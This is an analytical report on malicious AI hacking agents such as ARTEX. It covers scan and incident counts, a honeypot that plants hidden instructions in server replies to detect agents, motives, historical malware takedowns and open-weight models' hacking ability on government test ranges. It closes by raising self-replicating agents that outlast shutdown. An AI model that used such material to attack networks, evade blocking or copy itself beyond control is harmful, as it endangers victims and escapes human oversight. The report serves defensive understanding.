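Anyone who runs ARTEX has to host its console, and many users leave it open to the internet. Every version shows the same browser-tab icon, so companies that scan the internet can recognise the console.

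A scan by Censys found 1,465 machines with an exposed console on 5 November (Lake, 2026, *ARTEX*). In early November, the FBI reported over 1,600. Greig attributes that figure to Censys too, and a slightly later scan could explain the difference, though nobody has confirmed this. Both figures overstate the number of separate users. Censys notes that about 650 of its 1,465 machines sat in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which leaves roughly 815 that look distinct (Poireault, 2026, *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*).

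The security company Intezer published a much larger count, covering 1 June to 24 November. It found 8,427 consoles, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the developer withdrew the code. Intezer recorded fewer than 10 new consoles a week in August and between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

The Hacker News points out that many of the consoles in these counts belong to researchers and to testers whom companies pay to attack their systems, so the totals don't measure the number of attackers. Someone who installs ARTEX out of curiosity and deletes it the next day adds as much to the total as a criminal gang does. The scans also miss every console behind a firewall, which is why the FBI expected the true number of installations to be significantly higher. Careful attackers have good reason to hide their consoles, so the count probably leaves out some of the most competent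 criminals.

On 155 of the machines Censys found, about one in ten, it also found another program that it classifies as a threat. Some of these programs were ordinary criminal tools for controlling hacked computers. Others were rival AI frameworks, including CyberStrikeAI, which was on 70 machines. An honest tester might well install a rival framework for comparison, so 155 could be too high as a count of malicious users. It could also be too low, because an attacker can keep other tools on a separate server.

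The "first seen" date may also be later than the installation date, because a crawler, the program that gathers such data, visits each internet address only occasionally. It may record a console weeks after somebody set it up, or only once the owner removes a firewall. Intezer's count also treats each address as a separate console, so a console that moves to another server is counted again. The median console stayed reachable for eight days. An operator who changed address every eight days between 8 October and 24 November would be counted about six times.

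The eight-day median probably understates how long consoles last, because about 4,200 of them, half of the total, were online in the final week, and the data end before showing how long those lasted. The 4,200 figure is also a better estimate of how many consoles are online at any one time than the six-month total of 8,427, because moves between servers inflate a one-week count much less than a six-month count.

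### Did the withdrawal make things worse?

Use of ARTEX was already growing quickly before the developer's withdrawal on 8 October, so The Hacker News's figures do not quite support its claim that the withdrawal was supposed to slow ARTEX down and "the opposite happened". By then, 831 consoles had appeared. Fewer than 10 a week arrived in August, so if July was no busier, about 750 of the 831 arrived between the start of September and the withdrawal. That is roughly 140 a week, more than ten times the August rate. CrowdStrike's report came out at about the same time as the withdrawal and Microsoft's less than two weeks later, and both gave the tool a great deal of publicity.

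Some of the growth after the withdrawal must be real. The 831 earlier consoles could in theory account for most of the later ones by changing address every few days, but they could hardly account for 4,200 in a single week. The withdrawal clearly failed to stop ARTEX from spreading. It may have sped up the spread by making news, or slowed it slightly, but there is no way to tell without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

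### A decoy for AI attackers

A console shows that somebody has installed a framework, but not whether they attack anyone. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, looked at attacks instead. It set up honeypots and measured how many of the attacks on them came from agents.

The honeypots looked like servers with weak passwords, and Palisade made them easy to find in the search engines that hackers use. It used two tests to tell agents from other intruders. The first hid instructions in the text that the server sent back, such as a remark that the password was the name of the first US president. An ordinary attack script cannot interpret such a remark, but a language model or a person can and may act on it. The second test therefore measured response time, to separate agents from people. In Palisade's own trials, agents often answered within about 1.5 seconds and people usually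 took noticeably longer. One intruder who followed the hidden instructions often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, and Palisade concluded that it was probably a human.

In three months the honeypots recorded 7,584,034 attempts. Seven intruders passed only the first test and one passed both. Palisade put the share of AI attacks at about 0.0001%, or one in a million, which matches a count of all eight. Counting only the confirmed agent, the one that passed both tests, gives about one in 7.6 million.

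These figures date from early 2025, before any of the criminal and espionage cases described above, so they are useful mainly as a baseline and are a poor guide to how common agents are now. The honeypots imitated only remote login to a server, whereas many ARTEX users attack web applications and cloud accounts. An agent that ignored the hidden instructions would have looked like a script, and one running on a slow model might have looked like a person. The percentage is also a share of all attempts, and much of the traffic to any exposed server comes from crude programs that fail repeatedly, so agents could do a large share of the damage while making a tiny share of the attempts.

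### What victims report

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had told the agency of incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks. ARTEX was the most prominent framework, and the NCSC named five others.

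Incident reports come closer to measuring harm than a scan does, since each one concerns a real target. But the announcement gave no numbers, and a marked rise could mean an increase from five incidents to twenty. Reports also depend on victims noticing the attack. Agents are currently noisy and easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be quieter. Part of the rise could also come from better recognition, because from October investigators had a name and a list of signs to look for. That is unlikely to explain all of it, since the number of consoles also multiplied in September, before the publicity began, and consoles are counted in an almost entirely different way from incidents.

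American officials have been similarly vague about numbers. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, calls ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. (The Trump administration has ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The notice describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks.

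The few exact tallies are small. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* lists seven incidents and three groups of attackers since late July 2026. The incidents include JADEPUFFER and a July attack on Taiwan's government, in which nearly autonomous agents took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a short news digest, mentions that Switzerland has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents. These tallies are minimums, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed, recognised as the work of an agent and reported publicly.

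| Measure | Result | What it counts | What it misses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, early 2025 | 1 confirmed and 7 possible agents in 7.6 million attempts | Agents attacking weak login servers | Other targets; agents that ignore the bait | Palisade Research |
| Scan, November 2026 | 1,465 machines, about 815 of them distinct | Exposed ARTEX consoles | Hidden consoles; whether the user is malicious | Lake and Poireault |
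| Crawl data, June to November 2026 | 8,427 addresses, about 4,200 in the last week | Exposed ARTEX consoles | The same, and it counts moved consoles again | The Hacker News |
| NCSC reports since September 2026 | "A marked rise" | Incidents that victims reported | Attacks nobody noticed; any actual figure | Martin |
| Incident list since July 2026 | 7 incidents, 3 groups | Cases known to the public | Unpublished cases | Tenable |

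The number of projects depends on what one counts. Published accounts name eight frameworks: ARTEX, PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI, HexStrike AI, Cairn, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. Their developers mostly meant them for testing, but each can serve as the basis for any number of malicious projects. Censys found about one ARTEX machine in ten suspicious. If that share is roughly representative, people with bad intentions ran about 450 of the 4,200 ARTEX consoles online in late November. That estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, but it suggests that malicious installations far outnumber the publicly documented groups.

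### Why the total survives a shutdown

Individual installations do not last long. The population persists because new ones replace them, and that happens for reasons that a takedown leaves untouched.

These projects persist partly because the valuable part of a framework is its code, which is free to copy, and partly because an operator can replace each component separately. If a provider bans the account, ARTEX will work with another company's model. If the framework itself disappears, a competing framework does much the same job, and Silas Cutler, the researcher behind the Censys scan, found signs that operators already run several side by side. Blocking the attackers' addresses also works only briefly. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 copies of ARTEX from 11 forks and found that the agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes.

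The people who use these tools also outlast them. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, according to Greig, so the group is about five years older than ARTEX. It adopted the framework within a few months of its release and could drop it as quickly. The NCSC said of frameworks in general that "different tools come and go".

This evidence covers only about four months, from August to early December 2026. That is enough to show that ARTEX persisted after it was withdrawn, but not that malicious agents will remain common for years. Some of the surge presumably comes from curiosity, which fades. ChaosGPT drew a great deal of attention in 2023 but had hardly any successors with the same goal. The better reason to expect ARTEX and its relatives to last is that they offer people a way to make money, which ChaosGPT did not.

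### Who builds malicious agents, and for what

**Profit** is the most common motive in the documented cases. The South Korean attackers and the operators of GTG-2002 and JADEPUFFER all wanted money. Amazon also described a campaign that used faked live video to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

The low price of an attack explains much of the appeal. Suppose a campaign costs $300 to run, in line with Check Point's "few hundred dollars", and a success brings in $30,000. The attacker then breaks even if one campaign in a hundred succeeds. These illustrative figures leave out the attacker's time and the risk of prison, but they show how an agent that usually fails can still be worth running, and why others will want to take over when one criminal is arrested or loses interest. A trade has also grown up to supply these operators. Censys found software for relaying or reselling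 access to AI models on 43 of the ARTEX machines.

**States** employ people to steal secrets, so Storm-0940 and GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude, don't need each operation to pay for itself. A government that loses one team or set of accounts can assign another. Governments also have much less to fear from the police than criminals do.

Curiosity and the wish for recognition also help these projects persist, though less directly. Many of the people who star, fork and translate a hacking framework intend no harm, but they keep the code available and up to date for those who do. Publicity was probably the only purpose of ChaosGPT, but it is a weak motive for sustained work.

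In *Unethical Research* (2016), Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy tried to list everyone who might deliberately build a malevolent AI. Besides the armies, governments, companies and hackers already mentioned, they included criminals who want a machine to take the risks for them, doomsday cults, people who want to die, and psychopaths who want a place in the history books. The prediction about criminals describes today's ransomware agents rather well. Pistono and Yampolskiy also treated secrecy, especially closed source code, as a sign of malevolent design. ARTEX fits that description badly, because its code was public and its declared purpose was legitimate. Publishing the code let defenders study it, but also allowed thousands of people to copy it.

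### The few who would want a catastrophe

The list by Pistono and Yampolskiy includes people with very different aims but doesn't give the number of each. Nearly everyone behind the cases above wanted money or information, and such people have an interest in the world carrying on. An extortionist needs victims who can pay, and a spy needs a rival government with secrets worth reading. They may still cause terrible damage through carelessness, as in the JADEPUFFER case.

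In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres identified several kinds of people who might choose to wipe out humanity if they had the means. Some religious believers think a catastrophe will bring about a better world. Some radical environmentalists see humanity as a disease of the planet. A few people believe that ending all suffering would justify ending all life, and others, including some school shooters, have simply written that they want everyone dead.

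At least one such group, the Japanese apocalyptic sect Aum Shinrikyo, had trained scientists and plenty of money. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, but in 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The case supports Torres on the question of will. It also suggests that will and money have not been enough until now, because the technical work was too difficult.

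Counts of consoles and incidents don't measure how many people want a catastrophe. ARTEX could disappear or double in use without changing the size of that small group. But its members could download the same tools that other attackers use. Software that its author described as a testing aid reached thieves and a state espionage group within weeks. For now, such software would let someone who wants a catastrophe do serious but limited harm, because a framework for breaking into companies is still a long way from a means of killing everyone.

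Motive affects which countermeasures can work. Making attacks more expensive or less likely to succeed will deter some people who attack for profit. Someone who wants destruction for its own sake, and may not expect to survive it, has no profit to lose, so stopping them depends on whether they can obtain a sufficiently capable agent and whether anyone notices in time.

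## What does the history of malware suggest?

The record on ARTEX is short, but people have written malicious software, or malware, since the 1980s. In several cases, researchers measured what happened after its creators lost interest, the code leaked or the police intervened.

### Virus writers before there was money in it

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs and so spreads from machine to machine. Around 1990, an unusual number of viruses came from Bulgaria. The country had trained many young programmers but had little work for them, and it had no law against writing or spreading a virus.

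Most of the known Bulgarian virus writers were curious or wanted recognition. One wrote about 50 versions of his virus while competing against his own antivirus program. He took care not to destroy data, but about a dozen versions escaped from a shared computer and spread around the world. He had lost interest by about 1989. Another switched to writing antivirus software because viruses had become too easy to be interesting. A third, who called himself Dark Avenger, enjoyed the damage. His first virus quietly overwrote random parts of the victim's disk, so by the time anyone noticed, the backup copies were often corrupted too.

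Sarah Gordon, in *The Generic Virus Writer* (1994), looked for a typical virus writer and did not find one. Her survey and interview requests drew 64 responses, three of them hostile, and she studied four people in detail: a teenager, a student, an employed adult and a student who had stopped writing viruses. The teenager and the first student reasoned about moral problems much as other people their age do, while the adult's moral reasoning was less mature than that of adults who had never written viruses. The former writer had quit because he was busy and bored. Gordon could not confirm that everyone who responded had written a virus, but all four people she studied in detail had written viruses that infected the public's computers.

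The first student soon stopped, after a victim confronted him, and took a job in the software industry. The teenager and the adult kept distributing viruses. Some virus writers therefore quit as they grew up, but newcomers more than replaced them. Gordon (1999), in *Throwback Thursday*, put the number of known viruses at about 3,200 in October 1993 and 30,000 in May 1999. Over the same period, the number spreading among users rose only from 71 to about 150, so the share that spread fell from 2.2% to 0.5%. Some of the rest never left their authors' private collections, and others went straight to antivirus researchers. These figures do not measure damage, because each virus counts once, however many computers it infects.

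Money later drew different people to writing malware. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015) describes a shift from lonely teenagers to criminal gangs with multimillion-dollar businesses, and to governments. These gangs and governments have less reason than the teenagers to stop when the work becomes dull, and the same is presumably true of the extortionists and spies who now use AI agents.

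### What happens when the code gets out

By 1991, Bulgarian virus writers had an online exchange where anyone who uploaded a new virus could download all the others. At least one person wrote a virus to get in. The exchange also offered source code, the readable form of a program that other programmers can modify. Elsewhere, variants of four viruses whose source code had been published already made up about a fifth of all viruses known at the time. The same thing happened on a more professional level in 2011, when the source code of Zeus, a kit for stealing online banking passwords, leaked and other criminals built new kits from it.

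Mirai shows the effect of a release in more detail. The program took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers, mostly by trying factory-set passwords. Its operators combined the devices into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control. They used it for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) found that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours in August 2016 and held 200,000 to 300,000 in September.

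On 30 September 2016, Mirai's source code appeared on HackForums, a large hacking forum. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) suggests that Mirai's author feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 groups of control servers that shared no equipment with each other. One person could have run several of these groups, but the release had clearly produced many competing operators.

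The number of hijacked devices did not grow to match. Apart from a brief peak of 600,000 in late November, all the botnets together had no more devices than the original had alone, and by the end of February 2017 the total had fallen to about 100,000. The operators were competing for the same badly protected devices, and Mirai removed rival infections from each device it took over. The November peak came from a variant that exploited a flaw in home routers. Infections probably fell afterward because Deutsche Telekom quickly repaired its routers after its customers suffered an outage. A new way into devices therefore mattered more than additional attackers, although the release made it easier to add that new way to a working botnet.

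Most of the groups were also small. Antonakakis and colleagues roughly estimated their size by counting how often machines on one large American internet provider's network looked up each group's servers. On their busiest days, the three largest groups had about 61,000, 58,000 and 36,000 lookups, and the fourth had fewer than 10,000. These three largest groups carried out the best-known attacks, including one that disrupted Dyn, an infrastructure company, and made Twitter and Netflix unavailable to many users.

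Copies can still be dangerous. The group that attacked Dyn three weeks after the release was apparently a newcomer rather than Mirai's original operator, and it became the largest of all the Mirai groups. Most people who used the published code got a weak botnet, but at least one got a very strong one, and nobody could have identified that person in advance. ARTEX may follow the same course. If so, the thousands of consoles that scanners have found matter less than whether a few of them belong to groups as capable as Storm-0940.

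### How long takedowns last

Police have shut down many criminal services, but researchers rarely have good figures from before and after a shutdown. The main exception is the market for booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Booters often advertise a running total of their attacks, and researchers run decoy machines that record attacks passing through them.

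Collier and colleagues used the decoys' records from June 2016 to April 2019 to model how many attacks to expect each week, allowing for steady growth and seasonal patterns such as school holidays. They then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected number and matched them to events in the news. In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues studied a larger police campaign that began in December 2022.

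| Action | Effect on attacks | How long it lasted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% below the expected level | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| British police buy warning adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth in attacks on UK targets stops | 7 to 8 months | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% below the expected level | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
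| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% below the expected level | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | Down 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most | Vu and colleagues |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | Little or none | – | Vu and colleagues |

The figures from Collier and colleagues probably make police action look more effective than it usually is. Because they began with drops in attacks and then looked for causes, an operation that achieved nothing would not appear in their results. In April 2017, for example, a British court sentenced the operator of Titaniumstresser, a booter reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks, and no significant fall followed. But the differences between countries are consistent with a real effect. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell clearly in the United States and Germany, but not in Russia, which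 does not readily extradite its citizens. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which used traffic data from internet companies, also found that the December 2018 seizures reduced attacks only temporarily. Its estimate of the fall was smaller, possibly because it covered only a few months and so could not adjust for seasonal changes.

The websites recovered much faster than the market did. Vu and colleagues found that more than half of the sites seized in December 2022 came back under new addresses, typically within one day. All of those seized in May 2023 returned, typically within two days. The revived sites looked almost the same but had 80 to 90% fewer visitors than before, because customers had lost track of them or no longer trusted them. The total number of attacks still returned to normal within weeks, so many of those customers presumably found another supplier.

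This explains why closing a section of HackForums worked for longer than seizing Webstresser, the biggest booter. Customers used that section to compare booters and learn which ones worked, so closing it made every seller harder to find. Seizing Webstresser left the two biggest remaining booters largely unaffected. It also provoked revenge against the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, and attacks on the country more than doubled for four weeks.

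The adverts were the cheapest measure and had the longest effect. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) spent a few thousand pounds on adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on the UK stopped growing while those on the United States kept rising, but growth resumed in the UK after the adverts ended. Collier and colleagues think the warnings worked because many new users believed that booters were harmless and more or less legal. Similar adverts might put off a teenager about to use a hacking framework against a school, but they would not deter a state espionage team.

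More professional operations have also recovered from takedowns, but more slowly. In January 2021, police in several countries disrupted Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. It returned ten months later.

LockBit is harder to judge. It supplied ransomware to affiliates, criminals who carried out the attacks and kept 80% of each ransom. Trend Micro attributes 25 to 33% of all ransomware attacks in 2023 to it. Police took over its websites in February 2024. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that the average monthly number of LockBit attacks in the UK then fell by 73%, and that the remaining attackers seemed less skilled.

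Infosecurity Magazine's *LockBit Most Prominent Ransomware Actor in May 2024* (2024), however, reports a comeback by LockBit after the takedown. An analyst at the security company NCC Group thought the gang might have kept its best affiliates and even attracted new ones. But the National Crime Agency found that LockBit was padding its new list of victims with organisations it had attacked before the takedown and with other gangs' victims. Rankings of ransomware gangs often rely on such lists, so the padding may partly explain the apparent comeback.

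Even if LockBit had disappeared, its affiliates would have kept their skills. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* describes affiliates moving to rival groups after police disrupted LockBit and another gang, ALPHV. Play, one of the groups that became more active, went from five breaches in January 2024 to 43 in March and 25 in April. A researcher quoted by Computer Weekly a year after the takedown said that affiliates were "scattering to new schemes or turning to independent operations". The 73% fall therefore measures the damage to LockBit, and ransomware as a whole probably fell much less.

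Few operations in other criminal markets have done better. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) concludes that police actions often had only a temporary impact. But a few weeks with a third fewer attacks spares many victims. Police who expect the effect of an operation to fade can plan the next one in advance, as they did with the booters, although the second round in 2023 suggests that repetition alone is not enough.

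### Cobalt Strike, the closest parallel

Viruses and botnets were malicious from the start, whereas ARTEX and similar frameworks are testing tools that criminals have adopted. Cobalt Strike is another such tool. The security company Fortra sells it to professionals hired to test organisations' defences by attacking their systems. Criminals use pirated copies to control computers they have broken into, often before installing ransomware.

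In April 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, which helps healthcare companies share security information, began a joint campaign against these copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes this as a new approach for the company, which had previously attacked the control servers of one malware family at a time. Now it was trying to remove illegal copies of a legitimate product wherever it found them.

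Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* (2025) reports that the number of unauthorised copies of the software seen in use fell by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners seized more than 200 web domains. In July 2024, police in Operation Morpheus reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) went offline. By early 2025, removing a copy after it was found took less than a week on average in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

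Fortra has an interest in reporting good news about its own product, and it gives no underlying counts for the 80%. An outside measure shows a smaller change. According to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Cobalt Strike accounted for more than half of the control servers that the company linked to offensive security tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Part of that decline occurred because Recorded Future had begun to track more tools, and the number of Cobalt Strike detections fell only slightly.

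Both accounts can be true. Fortra counts pirated copies from 2023 onwards, so most of the fall may have come before 2025. Recorded Future compares 2024 with 2025 and doesn't separate pirated copies from licensed ones. Together they suggest that the campaign made piracy much less common but didn't end Cobalt Strike's dominance. Recorded Future attributes that dominance partly to leaked source code that has been available for years. Some attackers may also have switched tools. RedGuard, a competing program, rose from about 2% to 5% of the servers, and two others grew even faster from a smaller base. But these increases might come from better detection, and nobody has shown that these programs' users previously used Cobalt Strike.

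The campaign still did better than most of the booter seizures, and persistence is a likely reason. Fortra and its partners sent removal requests for two years, automated much of the work and checked whether removed copies reappeared, so a pirate who set up a new server could expect to lose that one too.

Repeating this with ARTEX would be difficult. Fortra owns Cobalt Strike and sells licences for it, so it can object to any pirated copy without showing that the user attacked someone. ARTEX's developer gave the code away, and some of the people running it are honest testers, so a hosting company would need some evidence of a crime before it removed a console. The median ARTEX console stayed reachable for about eight days, so a removal process that takes one to two weeks would often finish after the operator had moved. ARTEX also has no company like Fortra that would do this work to protect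 its product.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Copies of older malware had so much in common that defenders could often act against all of them at once. When Mirai searched for new devices, each probe carried a number that should have been random but always matched the address it was going to. Antonakakis and colleagues used this match to follow the botnet's growth hour by hour. They recorded 116.2 billion matching probes in seven months, when they would have expected about 86 by chance. Copies of the variant that spread through home routers all depended on one flaw, which a single repair could close.

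An agent is less predictable than traditional malware. JADEPUFFER's agent rewrote its own program after a failed login, and ARTEX's agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes. If a company fixes the flaw an agent used, the agent can look for another. Some common features remain, such as ARTEX's browser-tab icon, which help with counting installations and tracing operators. But these features belong to the scaffold, so a victim may never see them in the attack.

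Agents are harder to run than Mirai was because they need more computing power. Mirai ran on cheap cameras and routers, most of which sent probes at less than 250 bytes per second, and the owners unknowingly paid for the electricity. A camera cannot run a capable language model, so an agent's operator has to pay a provider, steal access or find a powerful computer. Somebody also has to install each copy of ARTEX, whereas Mirai spread by itself. Mirai hijacked far more devices in its first day than the total number of ARTEX consoles scanners have found.

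Shutting down one supplier can disrupt many criminals who depend on it. After police seized the booter Webstresser, a number of smaller booters also vanished, probably because they had been reselling its attacks. Booters were also vulnerable to losing payment services. Collier and colleagues cite a study of the booter vDOS after PayPal closed accounts linked to such services. Only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, although the business probably remained profitable. AI providers may be in a similar position to PayPal, since they supply something that most attackers cannot build for themselves. The comparison is weaker where attackers who lose an account can switch to open-weight models or hijacked servers.

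A mediocre agent is also easier to improve than a mediocre virus. Most people who copied a virus in the 1990s lacked the programming skill to make it much better, which is one reason so few viruses ever spread. Someone who runs a mediocre agent can connect a stronger model to the same scaffold. If better models make weaker groups capable too, the old pattern, in which a few capable groups do most of the harm, may not hold for agents.

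## What can these agents do with the models available to them?

How much harm a weak group can do with an agent depends on which model it can get. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are the strongest, but they refuse some requests and the provider may be monitoring their use. The best open-weight models therefore set the level of skill that any determined builder can count on.

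### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier.

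The figure depends on when the lag is measured. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Raschka also compares only public models, and developers may reach a given score in private well before they release anything.

Other general measures give somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can finish. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put one strong open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

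For most malicious agents hacking skill matters more than general ability, and the gap in hacking is probably wider than Raschka's three months. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests what AI models can do in an attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, makes two comparisons:

- **Separate hacking tasks.** AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The easiest need only a technical background, and the hardest usually take a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months before it.
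- **A long attack on a simulated company network.** Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, since it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found nearly the same gap for a newer model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

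| What the test measures | Open-weight model | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | The best at each time | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Several | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| General ability, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Separate hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
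| Simulated network attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking index, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models have been catching up. But the gap in months doesn't measure the difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its figure is not a prediction of whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

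Open-weight models cost much less to run. AISI caps each network attack at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of that length cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. This fits the FBI's finding that DeepSeek's cheaper models were the most common choice on attackers' copies of ARTEX. The low price helps only if the model sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far into the network than GLM-5.2. Refusals hardly hindered either model in AISI's tests.

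### Attacks on simulated company networks

The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks that AISI calls cyber ranges, has about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, from scouting to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete solutions. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

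A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. The Decoder noted that the best models had outgrown AISI's tests.

Open-weight models were well short of this level in July. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. If the usual gap of four to seven months held, some open-weight model would have matched the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI's July tests were too early to show whether one did.

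#### Zero Energy

The designers of The Last Ones built in weaknesses for the attacker to find, which made it easier to attack. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy represents the office network of a fictional firm that produces valuable commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and nobody planted a way in.

Two OpenAI models have solved Zero Energy, one of AISI's ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

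*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes its title from the fastest run, which lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both median costs are far less than the ransoms of more than $500,000 that GTG-2002 sometimes demanded.

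#### What the ranges lack

The main thing missing from both ranges is a defender. In The Last Ones, setting off an alarm doesn't hinder a model, because nobody is there to respond. Zero Energy has stronger protections but also no security team. AISI therefore does not claim that a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage in a live network. On a real network, the security team would have 15 hours to notice an agent that takes that long, and a single alarm in the first hour might end the attack.

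KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* lists other differences. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to the inside of the network at the start than AISI had intended, though they had no passwords, and nobody knows how much that helped. But a real company usually has employees who can fall for a fake email and old machines that nobody has updated, so some real networks are easier to enter than this range.

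The NCSC published its own assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the same day. The title is more alarming than the passages KBY Technologies quotes. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those without basic protections. It also thought defenders could probably detect such attacks.

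Tests on real software and hardware also suggest limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes challenges in which a model has to find unknown flaws in such products. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top level, which Irregular calls "Elite".

A builder without a laboratory's resources cannot simply buy this performance, because AISI tested the OpenAI models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, and paying customers get them with those safeguards on. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027. If they trail GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched in mid-November, by AISI's gap of four to seven months, they would reach it between March and June.

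### Can an agent copy itself?

A self-replicating agent copies its model, scaffold and instructions to another machine, where the copy runs by itself. If an agent could do this on its victims' machines, its operator would no longer have to replace a lost server, and shutting down one copy would leave the rest running.

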